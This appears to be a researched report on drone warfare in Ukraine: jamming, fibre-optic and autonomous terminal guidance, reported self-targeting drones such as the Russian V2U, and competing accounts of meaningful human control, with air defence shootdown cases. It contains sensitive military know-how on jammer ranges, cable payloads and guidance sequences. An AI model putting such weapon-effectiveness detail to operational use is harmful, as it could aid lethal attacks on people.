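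Musk's argument about the terms of service deserves more sympathy. A company that sells internet access to households may not want people to use its service to kill, and its other customers have an interest in its satellites not becoming targets. But Starshield exists for military use. If the American government objected to particular operations, it could have named them, given notice and exempted drones already in flight. That would have avoided most of the danger to people on the ground.

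Ukraine's obvious response is to use another network. *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine’s Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors* (Vivdych, 2026) reports interest in Eutelsat, a European operator. But Eutelsat's low-orbit network has only about 650 satellites, and switching to it would give a different company and different governments the same power over the link. A Ukrainian drone battalion told Militarnyi that it had always expected Starlink to be disrupted and had systems that did not need it. Some drones avoid satellites by trailing a cable, which keeps the pilot in control. Others finish the attack automatically, and once that starts, neither the pilot nor a foreign government can call them back.

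## Jamming at the front: fibre-optic cable and automatic guidance to the target

Near the front line in Ukraine, soldiers fly most attack drones over a few kilometres without using satellites. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with four propellers and a forward-facing camera. The pilot wears goggles that show the camera's view, steers by hand and usually flies the drone straight into the target, where a charge of up to 1.5 kg explodes.

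Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV team in the Donbas and kept statistics on its flights. He reports in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that the drone hit its intended target and exploded in 43 per cent of flights, and that enemy jamming brought it down in 31 per cent.

FPVs were developed from racing drones, which hobbyists built to be agile rather than stable. An FPV cannot really hover, so the pilot has little time to study a target. To save money, the manufacturers of the Ukrainian drones left out the compass, satellite navigation and inertial system. The pilot has to recognise the ground in the picture, with help from a navigator who often has video from other drones as well. Without navigation instruments, an FPV that loses its link cannot fly home as a Predator can, so it crashes.

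### Why the link fails near the target

Jajcay's pilots worked up to 10 km from their targets. At that distance the line of sight is almost horizontal, so a row of trees 15 metres high hides nearly everything behind it below that height. A drone flying at 100 km/h and descending at 10 degrees takes about three seconds to drop the last 15 metres, and the pilot may have neither picture nor control during that time. Pilots can approach from higher up, point the drone at the target and rely on its momentum, but a target as small as a doorway is then much harder to hit.

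Jammers are also closest there. A drone receives noise from a jammer 300 metres away about 1,100 times as strongly as commands from an equally powerful transmitter 10 km away. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the American think tank CSIS, describes portable jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses 300 metres in 11 seconds, but that is when the pilot has the best view of the target and makes the final corrections.

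Some of the interference comes from friendly forces. Jajcay's team lost about 3 per cent of its flights to Ukrainian jammers switched on without warning, and at least another 3 per cent to other drones on the same frequency. Ukrainian infantry with portable jammers often turned them on when they heard any drone, before they knew whose it was.

### A cable instead of a radio

Russia began flying FPVs on fibre-optic cable in 2023, according to 404 Media. A reel under the drone unwinds as it flies, and light in the glass fibre carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Radio noise does not affect this link, and light crosses 20 km of fibre in a tenth of a millisecond. The pilot has a clear picture until impact and can still turn the drone away in the final moments, as far as its momentum allows.

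The cable also lets pilots fly where radio would fail. In RFE/RL's *Fiber-Optic Drones The New Must-Have In Ukraine War*, the communications specialist Serhii Beskrestnov says Ukrainian vehicles used to be safe on forest roads because the trees blocked the drones' radio signals. A Ukrainian team commander told the Kyiv Independent that a pilot can fly into a hangar, look around and strike at once. Because a fibre-optic drone has no radio transmitter to power, it can also land beside a road and wait for hours. The research group ISW describes Russian drones waiting in ambush this way on Ukrainian supply routes in early 2026.

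Range depends on how much cable the drone can lift. *Ukrainian drone maker is pitching its new five-inch strike FPV* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a small Ukrainian model that carries a one-kilogram charge and flies 6 km. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) said that some drones had cables of up to 50 km. One manufacturer released a video of a strike that it said took place at that distance, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable*. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones* (Safronov, 2026) reports that a Chinese company was selling 100 km reels in Russia by November 2026, but this does not prove that pilots can use the whole length in combat.

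Ordinary optical fibre is a quarter of a millimetre thick with its coating and weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre. Without the reel, 10 km weighs 0.7 kg and 100 km weighs 7 kg, nearly five times the heaviest charge on Jajcay's drones. A long cable needs a larger drone or leaves less capacity for explosives.

In April 2025 a fibre-optic FPV cost about $800, twice as much as a standard one, according to DroneXL (2025). 404 Media reports that demand from the war and from data centres has since driven up the price of fibre. The cable can snag, and it can tangle if the pilot circles or doubles back. A squad commander told DroneXL that each operator would fail five or six missions while learning. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) quotes a soldier whose unit took risks to carry faulty drones out and bring working ones back.

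Several pilots told Jajcay that they resisted using fibre, but their commanders have evidently chosen to use it anyway. Vivdych reports in *20% to 70%* (2026) that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones used by the Ukrainian National Guard, up from about 20 per cent. In November Russia was expanding its use of a cable-controlled version of the Molniya attack drone, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

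### Letting software finish the attack

In 2025 a Ukrainian pilot twice tried to hit a Russian drone team in warehouses near the border village of Borysivka, but jammers stopped both drones, according to a *New York Times* account reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Another pilot made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The Bumblebee has automatic terminal guidance, so the pilot can mark a target and let software steer the last part of the flight.

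CSIS describes the sequence for VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area by video. If interference starts on the way, the pilot can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
2. The pilot searches the picture, decides what to attack and marks it.
3. The software takes over the steering. It finds the marked object in each new picture and keeps the drone pointed at it.
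4. While the link works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards the thinner armour of a tank.
5. If the link fails, the drone continues the attack without the pilot.

The pilot can correct the attack only until the link breaks, and cannot know when that will happen. CSIS writes that Ukrainian operators can generally override automatic functions, but its description of VGI-9 mentions only small corrections after the target is marked. Anyone who marks a target near a jammer should therefore assume that the decision is final.

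Ukrainian systems can recognise a target from about 1 km away in combat and up to 2 km in good conditions. At 100 km/h, the last kilometre takes 36 seconds. If the jammer covers only the last 300 metres, the pilot can intervene for the first 25 seconds but not the last 11. If the link breaks as soon as the pilot has marked the target, the drone flies alone for all 36 seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to walk about 50 metres. By comparison, a Reaper crew with a working link cannot respond to someone who appears in the last four or five seconds.

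| | Radio | Fibre-optic cable | Automatic terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering near the target | Pilot, if the signal holds | Pilot | Software |
| Last chance to intervene | Before the link breaks | Just before impact | When marking the target, or later if the link holds |
| Result of a broken connection | The drone usually crashes | The drone usually crashes | The attack continues |
| Limit on range | Radio reach, often about 10 km | Length and weight of the cable | Radio reach, plus the distance flown after marking |

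When radio or cable control fails, the attack usually fails too. Soldiers want terminal guidance because it lets the attack continue without that control. The software follows the shape of a truck, so it would not detect that the people climbing out are civilians or are surrendering.

### How often the drones hit

| Type of control | Hits | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 43% of flights | Jajcay, from his own team's flights |
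| Radio, including missions declined before takeoff | 20–30% | Jajcay, same team |
| Radio | Usually 10–15%; skilled pilots 30–50% | Operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Radio, then with terminal guidance | 10–20%, rising to 70–80% | Soldiers and companies interviewed by CSIS |
| Bumblebee with terminal guidance | Over 70% | A sales pamphlet |

CSIS reports that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed that automatic guidance raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent. Some of them make guidance systems, though, and the study describes no trial that sent drones with and without it against the same targets under the same jamming. Its summary that guidance makes a strike "three to four times more likely to succeed" is true only if the old rate was 20 per cent. From 10 per cent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold.

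Jajcay's count is more reliable because he says exactly what he counted, but it covers only one team. Most of that team's missions were against targets that another weapon had already hit, and a damaged vehicle is presumably easier to hit than a moving one.

His figures nevertheless allow a rough check on the CSIS estimate. Jamming and interference of all kinds ended about 37 per cent of his team's flights. Of the remaining 63 per cent, 43 succeeded, so

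43 ÷ 63 ≈ 68 per cent

This is close to the rate claimed for terminal guidance, so the claim is plausible, at least if the targets protected by jammers were no harder to hit than the others. But because the calculation only removes the radio failures and assumes no help from software, a cable that rarely broke should bring a similar improvement.

The Bumblebee figure is the least reliable in the table because it comes from a pamphlet written to sell the drone (DroneXL, 2026). Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, so soldiers were using them, but that count doesn't measure how often they hit their targets.

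In 2024 the Ukrainian military began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million built that year. The CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted to raise the share to at least half in 2025 (Breaking Defense, 2025). It is unclear whether it succeeded, but *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of AI guidance on FPVs to 2025. In 2026 terminal guidance spread to larger drones that attack Russian supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

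### From following a target to choosing one

In most documented systems, a person still chooses the target. For instance, ISW describes the Russian Tyuvik as homing in on a target after an operator has selected it.

Recognition software can influence that choice. It outlines possible vehicles or soldiers in the picture, sometimes before the pilot has noticed them. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Ukrainian report by Мартищенко from autumn 2026, quotes someone delighted that the software could spot a target a kilometre away that a person might not see at all. A pilot who approves such a target is relying on the software to identify it. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, told the think tank CEPA that trees can confuse the algorithms, which also sometimes mistake glints in puddles for vehicles, so his operators have to double-check.

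Claims that drones are becoming more independent need scrutiny. The Russian manufacturer of the Lancet, an attack drone, says its software has become much better at steering the final approach, even against moving targets. Ukrainian specialists who examined video of one such strike, on a Ukrainian sea drone, told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's. However, a Lancet operator has described a function that he switches on near the target and that then "does the job". The specialists' doubts concern only this one attack, so they and the operator may both be right.

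The best evidence for a drone that chooses its own targets concerns another Russian model, the V2U. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Ukrainian analysts found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets in captured V2Us, but no equipment through which an operator could have controlled them. Observers also saw V2Us flying in groups, using painted markings to coordinate, and selecting targets independently. Without a radio, nobody could have marked a target during the flight, and preset coordinates alone would not explain the behaviour observers described. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, and has continued to do so despite civilian casualties.

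CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote later in 2026, appears to contradict this. It states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, although the V2U comes closest, but a few pages later it refers to Russia's "fully autonomous systems". The papers are probably using different definitions. A drone that plans its whole mission from a general goal is much more advanced than one that searches an area and attacks what it recognises. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon system does not require such planning, and the V2U very probably meets it.

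Two other reports from the war are less certain. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found readable object-recognition software in the wreckage of a drone. The software shows what the drone could look for, but it does not by itself establish whether the drone or a human pilot chose the target, because such software can also help pilots.

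The other report concerns Ukraine, where, according to drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, ten Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar cut their own links in mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the government has not confirmed this and officially has no such weapons in service. It adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. This is hard to reconcile with the guidance systems the Ukrainian army buys, unless the rule covers only the choice of target.

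Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that, outside the war, a Swedish drone selected and bombed a target with the help of a map people had drawn. People still make some decisions about such an attack beforehand, but they do not choose the particular target.

### Ground robots

Ground robots lose radio contact even more easily than low-flying drones. If the robot's antenna is 1 metre above the ground and the operator's is 2 metres, the radio horizon is about 10 km over smooth ground. A wall, a ditch or a ruined house can block the signal at much shorter range.

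In December 2024 Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPVs and no infantry. Some robots carried machine guns and others cleared mines. CSIS calls the attack the first fully unmanned operation, but people steered all the robots remotely. The use of ground robots has since grown quickly. The Decoder reports that Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, and that one operation captured a Russian position without infantry.

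Operators can keep contact with the robot by placing a relay in the air. With a relay drone at 100 metres, the radio horizon between the drone and the robot extends to about 45 km, and the signal passes over many obstacles on the ground. CSIS notes that soldiers can turn an ordinary FPV into a relay with the right equipment, but that relays are not always available or reliable. A robot could also carry a satellite terminal or trail a cable, although a terminal needs a clear view of the sky and other vehicles can drive over a cable.

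Unlike a drone, a ground robot that loses its link can stop without crashing. Stopping is safe for bystanders, but a robot standing still in the open is an easy target, and ISW reports that Russian forces hunt these machines on Ukrainian supply routes. Automatic driving would help, but in 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to develop it, partly because driving over broken ground is harder than flying above it.

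### Does jamming force autonomy?

Many soldiers and manufacturers argue that jamming forces them to make weapons autonomous. They say that if the enemy can cut the link, a drone that needs a human will fail, and the side that keeps humans in control will lose. *Defining Autonomy* makes a version of this argument when it calls the link the critical weakness of all today's unmanned systems. Axe thinks terminal guidance has largely solved the problem that disillusioned Jajcay.

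Jajcay's own figures support part of this. When enemy jamming causes nearly a third of flights to fail, a commander has a strong reason to want a drone that can finish the attack without a link. Jamming near the target is a good argument for automatic steering but a poor one for letting software decide what to attack, because the drone only needs to follow a target to finish the attack. If a portable jammer covers 300 metres and the pilot can mark a truck from a kilometre away, a person can choose the truck before the jamming begins.

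The spread of fibre-optic cable is the strongest evidence against the broader claim. The National Guard faced the same jammers as everyone else, and cable kept its pilots in control. Volkov's unit flew drones with AI targeting, yet CEPA reported that simpler fibre-optic drones still dominated the battlefield. Jajcay also expected relay drones and digital radios that change frequency to make the radio link more reliable. Cable, relay drones and these radios each let a human stay in control for longer, though none works everywhere.

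Armies want autonomy to save manpower and training time as well as to counter jamming. *Defining Autonomy* reports that a single FPV strike takes three to six people, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. A basic course for FPV pilots takes about five weeks, whereas people can learn to use automatic guidance in a day or less. These advantages would remain without jamming, so armies might well choose more autonomy for convenience and then describe it as a necessity.

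Commanders near the front also have weapons that need no link, such as mortars. According to Jajcay, an FPV mission costs about $500 and a mortar shell less than $100. He could not remember his team ever hitting a target beyond the range of mortars.

The argument is most convincing for moving targets far behind the front. Suppose a commander wants to hit trucks on a road 100 km away, satellite service is unavailable, and jamming cuts the radio link long before the drone arrives. A cable that long is heavy and likely to snag, and nobody can mark a truck before the drone's camera has seen it. The commander can instead bomb a bridge at known coordinates, wait for a link, or let software pick out the trucks. Jamming makes the first two options less attractive but does not rule them out.

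## What remote piloting shows about meaningful human control

The United Nations debate on autonomous weapons grew out of an earlier one about armed drones. On 3 November 2002 a missile, allegedly from an American Predator drone, killed six men in a car in Yemen. Later that month Asma Jahangir, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions (an independent expert who investigates unlawful killings), asked the American government how the attack complied with international law. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection of extracts from the rapporteurs' reports, shows how she and her two successors brought both subjects to the UN.

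Philip Alston, who succeeded her, wrote in May 2010 that the law treats a missile fired from a drone like one fired from a helicopter. He worried most that states able to kill without risking their own forces would stretch the rules on whom they may kill. He also doubted that good cameras were enough to protect civilians. In Afghanistan he had found that even troops on the ground often misunderstood local customs or believed false information, and he thought a crew thousands of miles away might know still less.

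That August, Alston called for "urgent consideration" of robotic weapons, including how they might help armies obey the law. His successor, Christof Heyns, reported on autonomous weapons in April 2013 and on drones in September. Heyns later explained that both are unmanned, but with an armed drone, people on the ground decide whom to attack and when to fire.

Alston had worried about how little drone crews might know, but they looked like a safeguard compared with a weapon that chose its own targets. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control*, a chapter from a book on remote warfare, instead stresses the similarities between drones and autonomous weapons. It describes autonomous weapons as an extreme form of remote warfare. Drones already separate their users from danger and from the experience of combat, and autonomous weapons also make it hard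 for people to question how software chose a target.

In May 2014 governments held their first talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Meaningful human control was already a major theme.

### Control over individual attacks

In April 2013 the campaign group Article 36 published a paper on British policy. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to establish what kind of control that should be.

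The phrase "meaningful human control" was not entirely new. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019), point to an earlier use in a 2001–02 article on robotic warfare. But Article 36 turned it into a proposed legal requirement with three parts:

- The people who plan and carry out an attack have adequate information about the area, the reasons for suggesting each target, the aim of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
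- A human operator starts the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for the outcome.

The group wanted this control over each attack. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), co-written by Moyes when he was Article 36's managing partner, explains why. The law of war obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to spare civilians. Roff and Moyes infer that a person must judge afresh what precautions each attack needs, at the lowest level of command where the law requires such a judgement. For example, a general who approves a campaign has not made that judgement about a truck that a machine finds a week later.

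One attack can include several targets, and the law sets no limit on how far apart they may be or how long the attack may last. If a commander could describe a month of searching a whole province as a single attack, control over individual attacks would mean very little. Roff and Moyes want governments to adopt the requirement partly to prevent such a broad reading of the word "attack".

### What each account requires

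Article 36 deliberately left room for negotiation, and others soon proposed their own conditions for meaningful human control. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons, published the strictest set in May 2014. The commander must know everything relevant about the place under attack and respond if the situation there differs from what the planners expected. The commander must also have time to deliberate and a way to stop the attack quickly. Meeting these conditions with a distant weapon effectively requires an unbroken communications link.

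Horowitz and Scharre object that war has never worked like this. People have used weapons without a perfect view of the target since at least the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. Their own three components (an informed decision, sufficient information, and a tested weapon with a trained operator) are meant to fit weapons that armies already use without controversy. The components therefore allow "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall, as long as the person who launches one understands what it will do.

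They still exclude some cases in which a person technically fires the weapon. In one example, someone in a room presses a button that fires a weapon each time a light comes on. That person knows nothing about the target, so the control is not meaningful.

Roff and Moyes list four elements of meaningful human control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability. They allow another system or process to intervene and stop a weapon that acts faster than people can, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. But they require a person's order before a weapon goes on from one attack to the next.

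The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account of meaningful human control in 2018. They started from a theory of free will in which people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons. Their *tracking* condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it. For example, if civilians walk into the target area, the attack should stop. Their *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

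Whether a weapon system meets the tracking condition does not depend on who operates the weapon. The crew had full control of the Predator over Uruzgan, but the system of analysts, pilots, radios and commanders failed the condition because it did not respond properly to the children in the vehicles. An autonomous weapon could in principle meet the condition, but its software would have to recognise everything that ought to stop an attack, which is far more than following the shape of a truck.

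Amoroso and Tamburrini, who wrote their report for ICRAC, moved away from its single strict standard. They want human control to do three jobs: prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. How much control this takes depends on the mission, the place and the weapon. They distinguish five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

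1. A person selects the targets and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

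Levels 1 and 2 would be the rule. Governments would have to agree on any exceptions, and level 5 would be ruled out. Approval might be enough for targets that planners had already identified, or in deserts and on the high seas where a person has confirmed that no civilians are present. A veto might be enough for purely defensive weapons, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship.

| Account | Must a person stay connected during the attack? |
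|---|---|
| Article 36 | No, but a person must start each attack |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Yes, in order to notice changes and stop the attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No, if the operator knew enough at launch |
| Roff and Moyes | Not always, but a person must order each new attack |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No, if the system itself responds to the right reasons |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Usually until a person has chosen or approved the target; throughout if the person has only a veto |

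Only ICRAC's 2014 standard requires a live link until impact for every distant weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini count a missile that locks onto a target chosen by a person as level 1, the highest level of human control, even if nobody can call it back. By the same reasoning, a Ukrainian pilot who marks a truck for automatic terminal guidance has level 1 control, even if jamming cuts the link a second later. Amoroso and Tamburrini also demand that human control prevent malfunctions from harming civilians, which is hard to reconcile with this rating because a pilot who has lost the link can no longer intervene.

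### A working link is not enough

Someone with a perfect connection to a weapon may still lack the time, information or authority to control it. In Uruzgan, the Predator crew had hours of video, but the lawyer who advised against an air strike had no quick way to reach the officer about to order one.

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts 2021), a study of air defence systems, reports that the crew had about ten seconds to interpret its radar. By the Iranian account, the crew tried to get authorisation but could not reach its superiors, because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. The crew was with its missiles and needed no distant link to fire them, but its connection to the people who could have forbidden the launch failed.

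The Ukrainian drone pilots of October 2026 were in almost the opposite position. They had lawful orders and live video of their targets, but someone outside their army had limited the speed at which their link worked.

These cases show that a link is not sufficient for human control, which is consistent with all the accounts above. The link still matters because other safeguards depend on it. Sharper pictures, stricter rules or a direct line to the analysts help during an attack only if the crew can still act on what it learns. If an analyst spots a child after the link has failed, nobody can act on the warning. A live link therefore deserves some weight in judging human control, but a government that points to one has not shown that the person using it can make a sound decision.

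### Setting limits beforehand

A person who cannot follow a weapon can still decide before launch what it may attack, where and for how long. Adam Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, bases his test of human control on such limits. In *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), he calls the standard of meaningful human control "useless, and potentially harmful" unless someone makes it more precise. He complains that nobody agrees whether it requires approval, supervision or only instructions in advance.

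Cook would have the lawyers who review new weapons assess three things together:

- *Time:* how long after people lose the ability to stop or divert the weapon it could still strike.
- *Geography:* how large an area it could strike in, and who is likely to be there.
- *Discernment:* how well it distinguishes its intended target from everything else.

A weapon that does badly on one or two of these has to do well on the rest. Most of the examples below are Cook's, but the drone example comes from the earlier discussion of terminal guidance.

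| Weapon | Longest time without human control | Where it can strike | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone with terminal guidance, target marked at 1 km | 36 seconds | Near the marked target | The object the pilot marked |
| AMRAAM air-to-air missile | Several minutes | In the air, within about 100 km | The aircraft the pilot designated |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that destroys radars | Up to 2.5 hours | A search area chosen beforehand | Radar signals on a preset list |
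| ACTUV, a planned American submarine hunter | Up to 90 days | Potentially huge areas of ocean | Presumably submarines' physical or electronic signatures |
| Anti-personnel mine | Decades | A few feet around each mine | Nothing; anyone can set it off |

Time matters because the operator's knowledge goes out of date. A pedestrian who walks 50 metres in 36 seconds could walk 12 km in two and a half hours, and a car at 60 km/h could cover 150 km. A commander who checks an area for civilians before launching a weapon like the Harpy therefore knows little about who will be there at the end of its flight, unless people rarely enter the area.

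A time limit also restricts the area. A weapon flying at speed v for a time t can reach any point within the distance vt, so the area within its reach is

area = π(vt)²

At 100 km/h, the area is about 3 square kilometres after 36 seconds and nearly 200,000 square kilometres after two and a half hours. A flight 250 times as long makes the area 62,500 times as large. A boundary programmed into the weapon can reduce the area, as long as the weapon can determine its position.

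Horowitz and Scharre's example of the thrown rock shows that people can control a weapon they cannot recall. It is less persuasive for a weapon that searches for hours, because a rock lands within seconds, close to where the thrower was looking.

Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that limits on area and time are usually enough, and the British military provides a good example. Brimstone, an air-launched missile, could search for targets within a box that the crew had drawn on a map. The British armed forces had reason to use a missile they already owned, but they decided that the box was insufficient in Afghanistan, where civilians and fighters mixed. They found this mode incompatible with their rules for using force there. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

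Limits set beforehand work much better for a bridge at known coordinates or a line of tanks that a person has already identified. The missiles may even divide the tanks among themselves, since a person has chosen every tank as a target. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this, and also that control at the planning stage, which the Dutch government has favoured, may be adequate for known fixed targets. Their objection concerns targets that appear during the mission.

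The Russian V2U drone, a recent cautionary example, very probably chose its own targets. Its makers or users presumably programmed limits into it, but these did not replace a person who could look at a particular target. A live link is unnecessary where people can reliably predict what the weapon will find. They rarely can in inhabited areas, and when they can't, someone needs to see the target before the weapon attacks it.

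### The link as a weakness

If a weapon cannot attack without a link, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. Cook gives three reasons why armed forces might want full autonomy: lost communications, the need to react very quickly, and the need to resist attacks by large numbers of missiles or drones. The link may fail because of a fault or jamming, or a crew may keep radio silence to avoid detection. Jajcay reports losses to jamming in the Donbas, which show how damaging it can be to depend on a link.

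Requiring a person to choose each target is less demanding than requiring an unbroken link. Ukrainian pilots often manage to choose each target by marking it early or controlling the drone through a cable. The requirement would still rule out some useful attacks on moving targets far behind the front, but the usefulness of those attacks does not show that a weapon without a link is under human control. Governments have accepted military disadvantages before, when they banned weapons such as blinding lasers.

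Removing the link still leaves other weaknesses that an enemy can exploit. A weapon that must stay inside a box on a map has to calculate its position, so false satellite signals could lead it outside the box while its computer still places it inside. An enemy can also try to make its recognition software misidentify things. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that researchers have repeatedly caused such software to make mistakes that a human operator would easily notice and avoid. Removing the link also removes the crew's chance to notice that the video does not match the map.

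Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when its link fails. If it holds its fire, an enemy can stop the mission by jamming the link. This gives the enemy a stronger reason to jam, which commanders may find hard to accept, but the loss of human control does not put more civilians in danger. If the weapon attacks on its own, jamming cuts off the last person who could have protected bystanders, possibly the enemy's own civilians.

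A better link would not solve the separate problem of the need for speed. Some missiles arrive too quickly for an operator to think, even one sitting next to the weapon. Armed forces have faced this problem in air defence for decades.

### What air defence has made normal

At least 89 countries operate air defence systems. Most diplomats and campaigners do not consider them a problem, because the systems defend a particular place, mostly shoot at missiles and aircraft, and let a person intervene. Bode and Watts, who disagree, catalogued 28 systems from public sources and found that operators had gradually gone from aiming weapons to monitoring computers. Several close-range systems reportedly need only about six seconds between detecting a target and firing at it, so an operator with a veto may have hardly any time to use it.

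They then examined four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft on five occasions.

| System and year | Aircraft | What went wrong for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, 1988 | Iranian airliner, 290 dead | Four minutes to decide during a sea battle; the crew thought the climbing airliner was descending |
| Patriot, 2003 | British Tornado and American F-18, three dead | Software took the Tornado for a missile; its crew had about a minute to decide and training to trust the system |
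| Buk, 2014 | Malaysian airliner over Ukraine, 298 dead | The launcher was operating alone, probably without civilian air traffic data |
| Tor-M1, 2020 | Ukrainian airliner over Iran, 176 dead | About ten seconds to interpret the radar, and no contact with superiors |

Bode and Watts argue that such systems have already lowered the standard of human control. Armed forces kept buying and upgrading the systems, treated most failures as human error, and so came to accept a very small role for the operator, though no government announced that a few seconds of supervision were enough. Since 1987, for example, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defence systems fire, but nobody has defined the phrase. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, said the requirement could mean little more than a "warm body" at the control station.

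If negotiators assume that existing air defences are acceptable, they may write this weak form of control into a treaty. The chapter published by E-International Relations gives a parallel from drone warfare, where repeated use made targeted killing seem acceptable to some states without any formal change in the law. Alston feared something similar in 2010.

The five incidents support only part of the argument. Bode and Watts chose them because they went wrong, so the incidents cannot show how often operators make good decisions. In 1988 the Aegis display correctly showed the airliner climbing, and the crew misread the situation. The captain of another American ship, the *Sides*, analysed the same radar data and did not fire. Stress and a confusing display explain the crew's mistake better than too much automation does. For example, the computer had changed the airliner's track number and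 reassigned the old number to another aircraft.

It is also unclear how much the Buk and Tor crews relied on automation. Bode and Watts themselves think the Tor was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused them. The Patriot is therefore the clearest case. Two of its 11 engagements during the 2003 operation, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. Its operators knew too little about the software's weaknesses to question it, although the army had seen it have problems identifying aircraft in earlier exercises.

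Standards of human control can rise as well as fall. After the shootdowns, the Americans required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the air force before firing, despite the considerable military disadvantage. Hawley complained that the requirement "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a procedure. Bode and Watts could not see most countries' rules for using force, so similar restrictions may exist elsewhere without appearing in their catalogue.

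There is good support for their more modest conclusion that having a person at the controls is poor evidence of meaningful control. They want any treaty to require that operators understand how the system selects targets and where it fails, know enough about the situation, and can question the computer's output. Operators should also be able to stop the attack.

Horowitz and Scharre treat existing defensive systems as examples of meaningful control, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow control by veto for some of them. The disagreement is smaller if the standard depends on what else could be in the sky. When a ship's gun fires at a missile skimming an empty sea, it is unlikely to kill a bystander. A Patriot or a Tor near an airport might be aiming at an airliner, so a few seconds to veto the shot is not enough.

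### Control over a weapon's whole life

Some experts and diplomats think the debate focuses too much on the last seconds before an attack. People also exercise control when they design and test a weapon, train its operators, write rules for its use and plan the mission. Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting, has argued that the decision to use force comes at the end of a long process involving many people. A pilot who bombs a target chosen by headquarters relies on the work of lawyers and intelligence officers, and nobody expects the pilot to repeat all of it.

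The cases in the previous sections support this view. The engineers who left the compass out of Ukrainian attack drones determined what those drones could do after losing their link. The people who wrote Patriot's software based its criteria for hostile missiles on types found around the world, although Iraq was the only enemy in that war. This made the system more likely to mistake a friendly jet for a missile, and the crew could not correct the criteria in the minute they had.

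Spreading control over many people can also weaken it, because each may assume that someone else has checked. Roff and Moyes accept that control must operate before, during and after the fighting, but they insist that decisions made during design or strategic planning cannot replace judgement about a particular attack. Bode and Watts agree that the interaction between operator and machine at the moment of use is decisive. They are right, because a designer cannot know who will be near the target years later.

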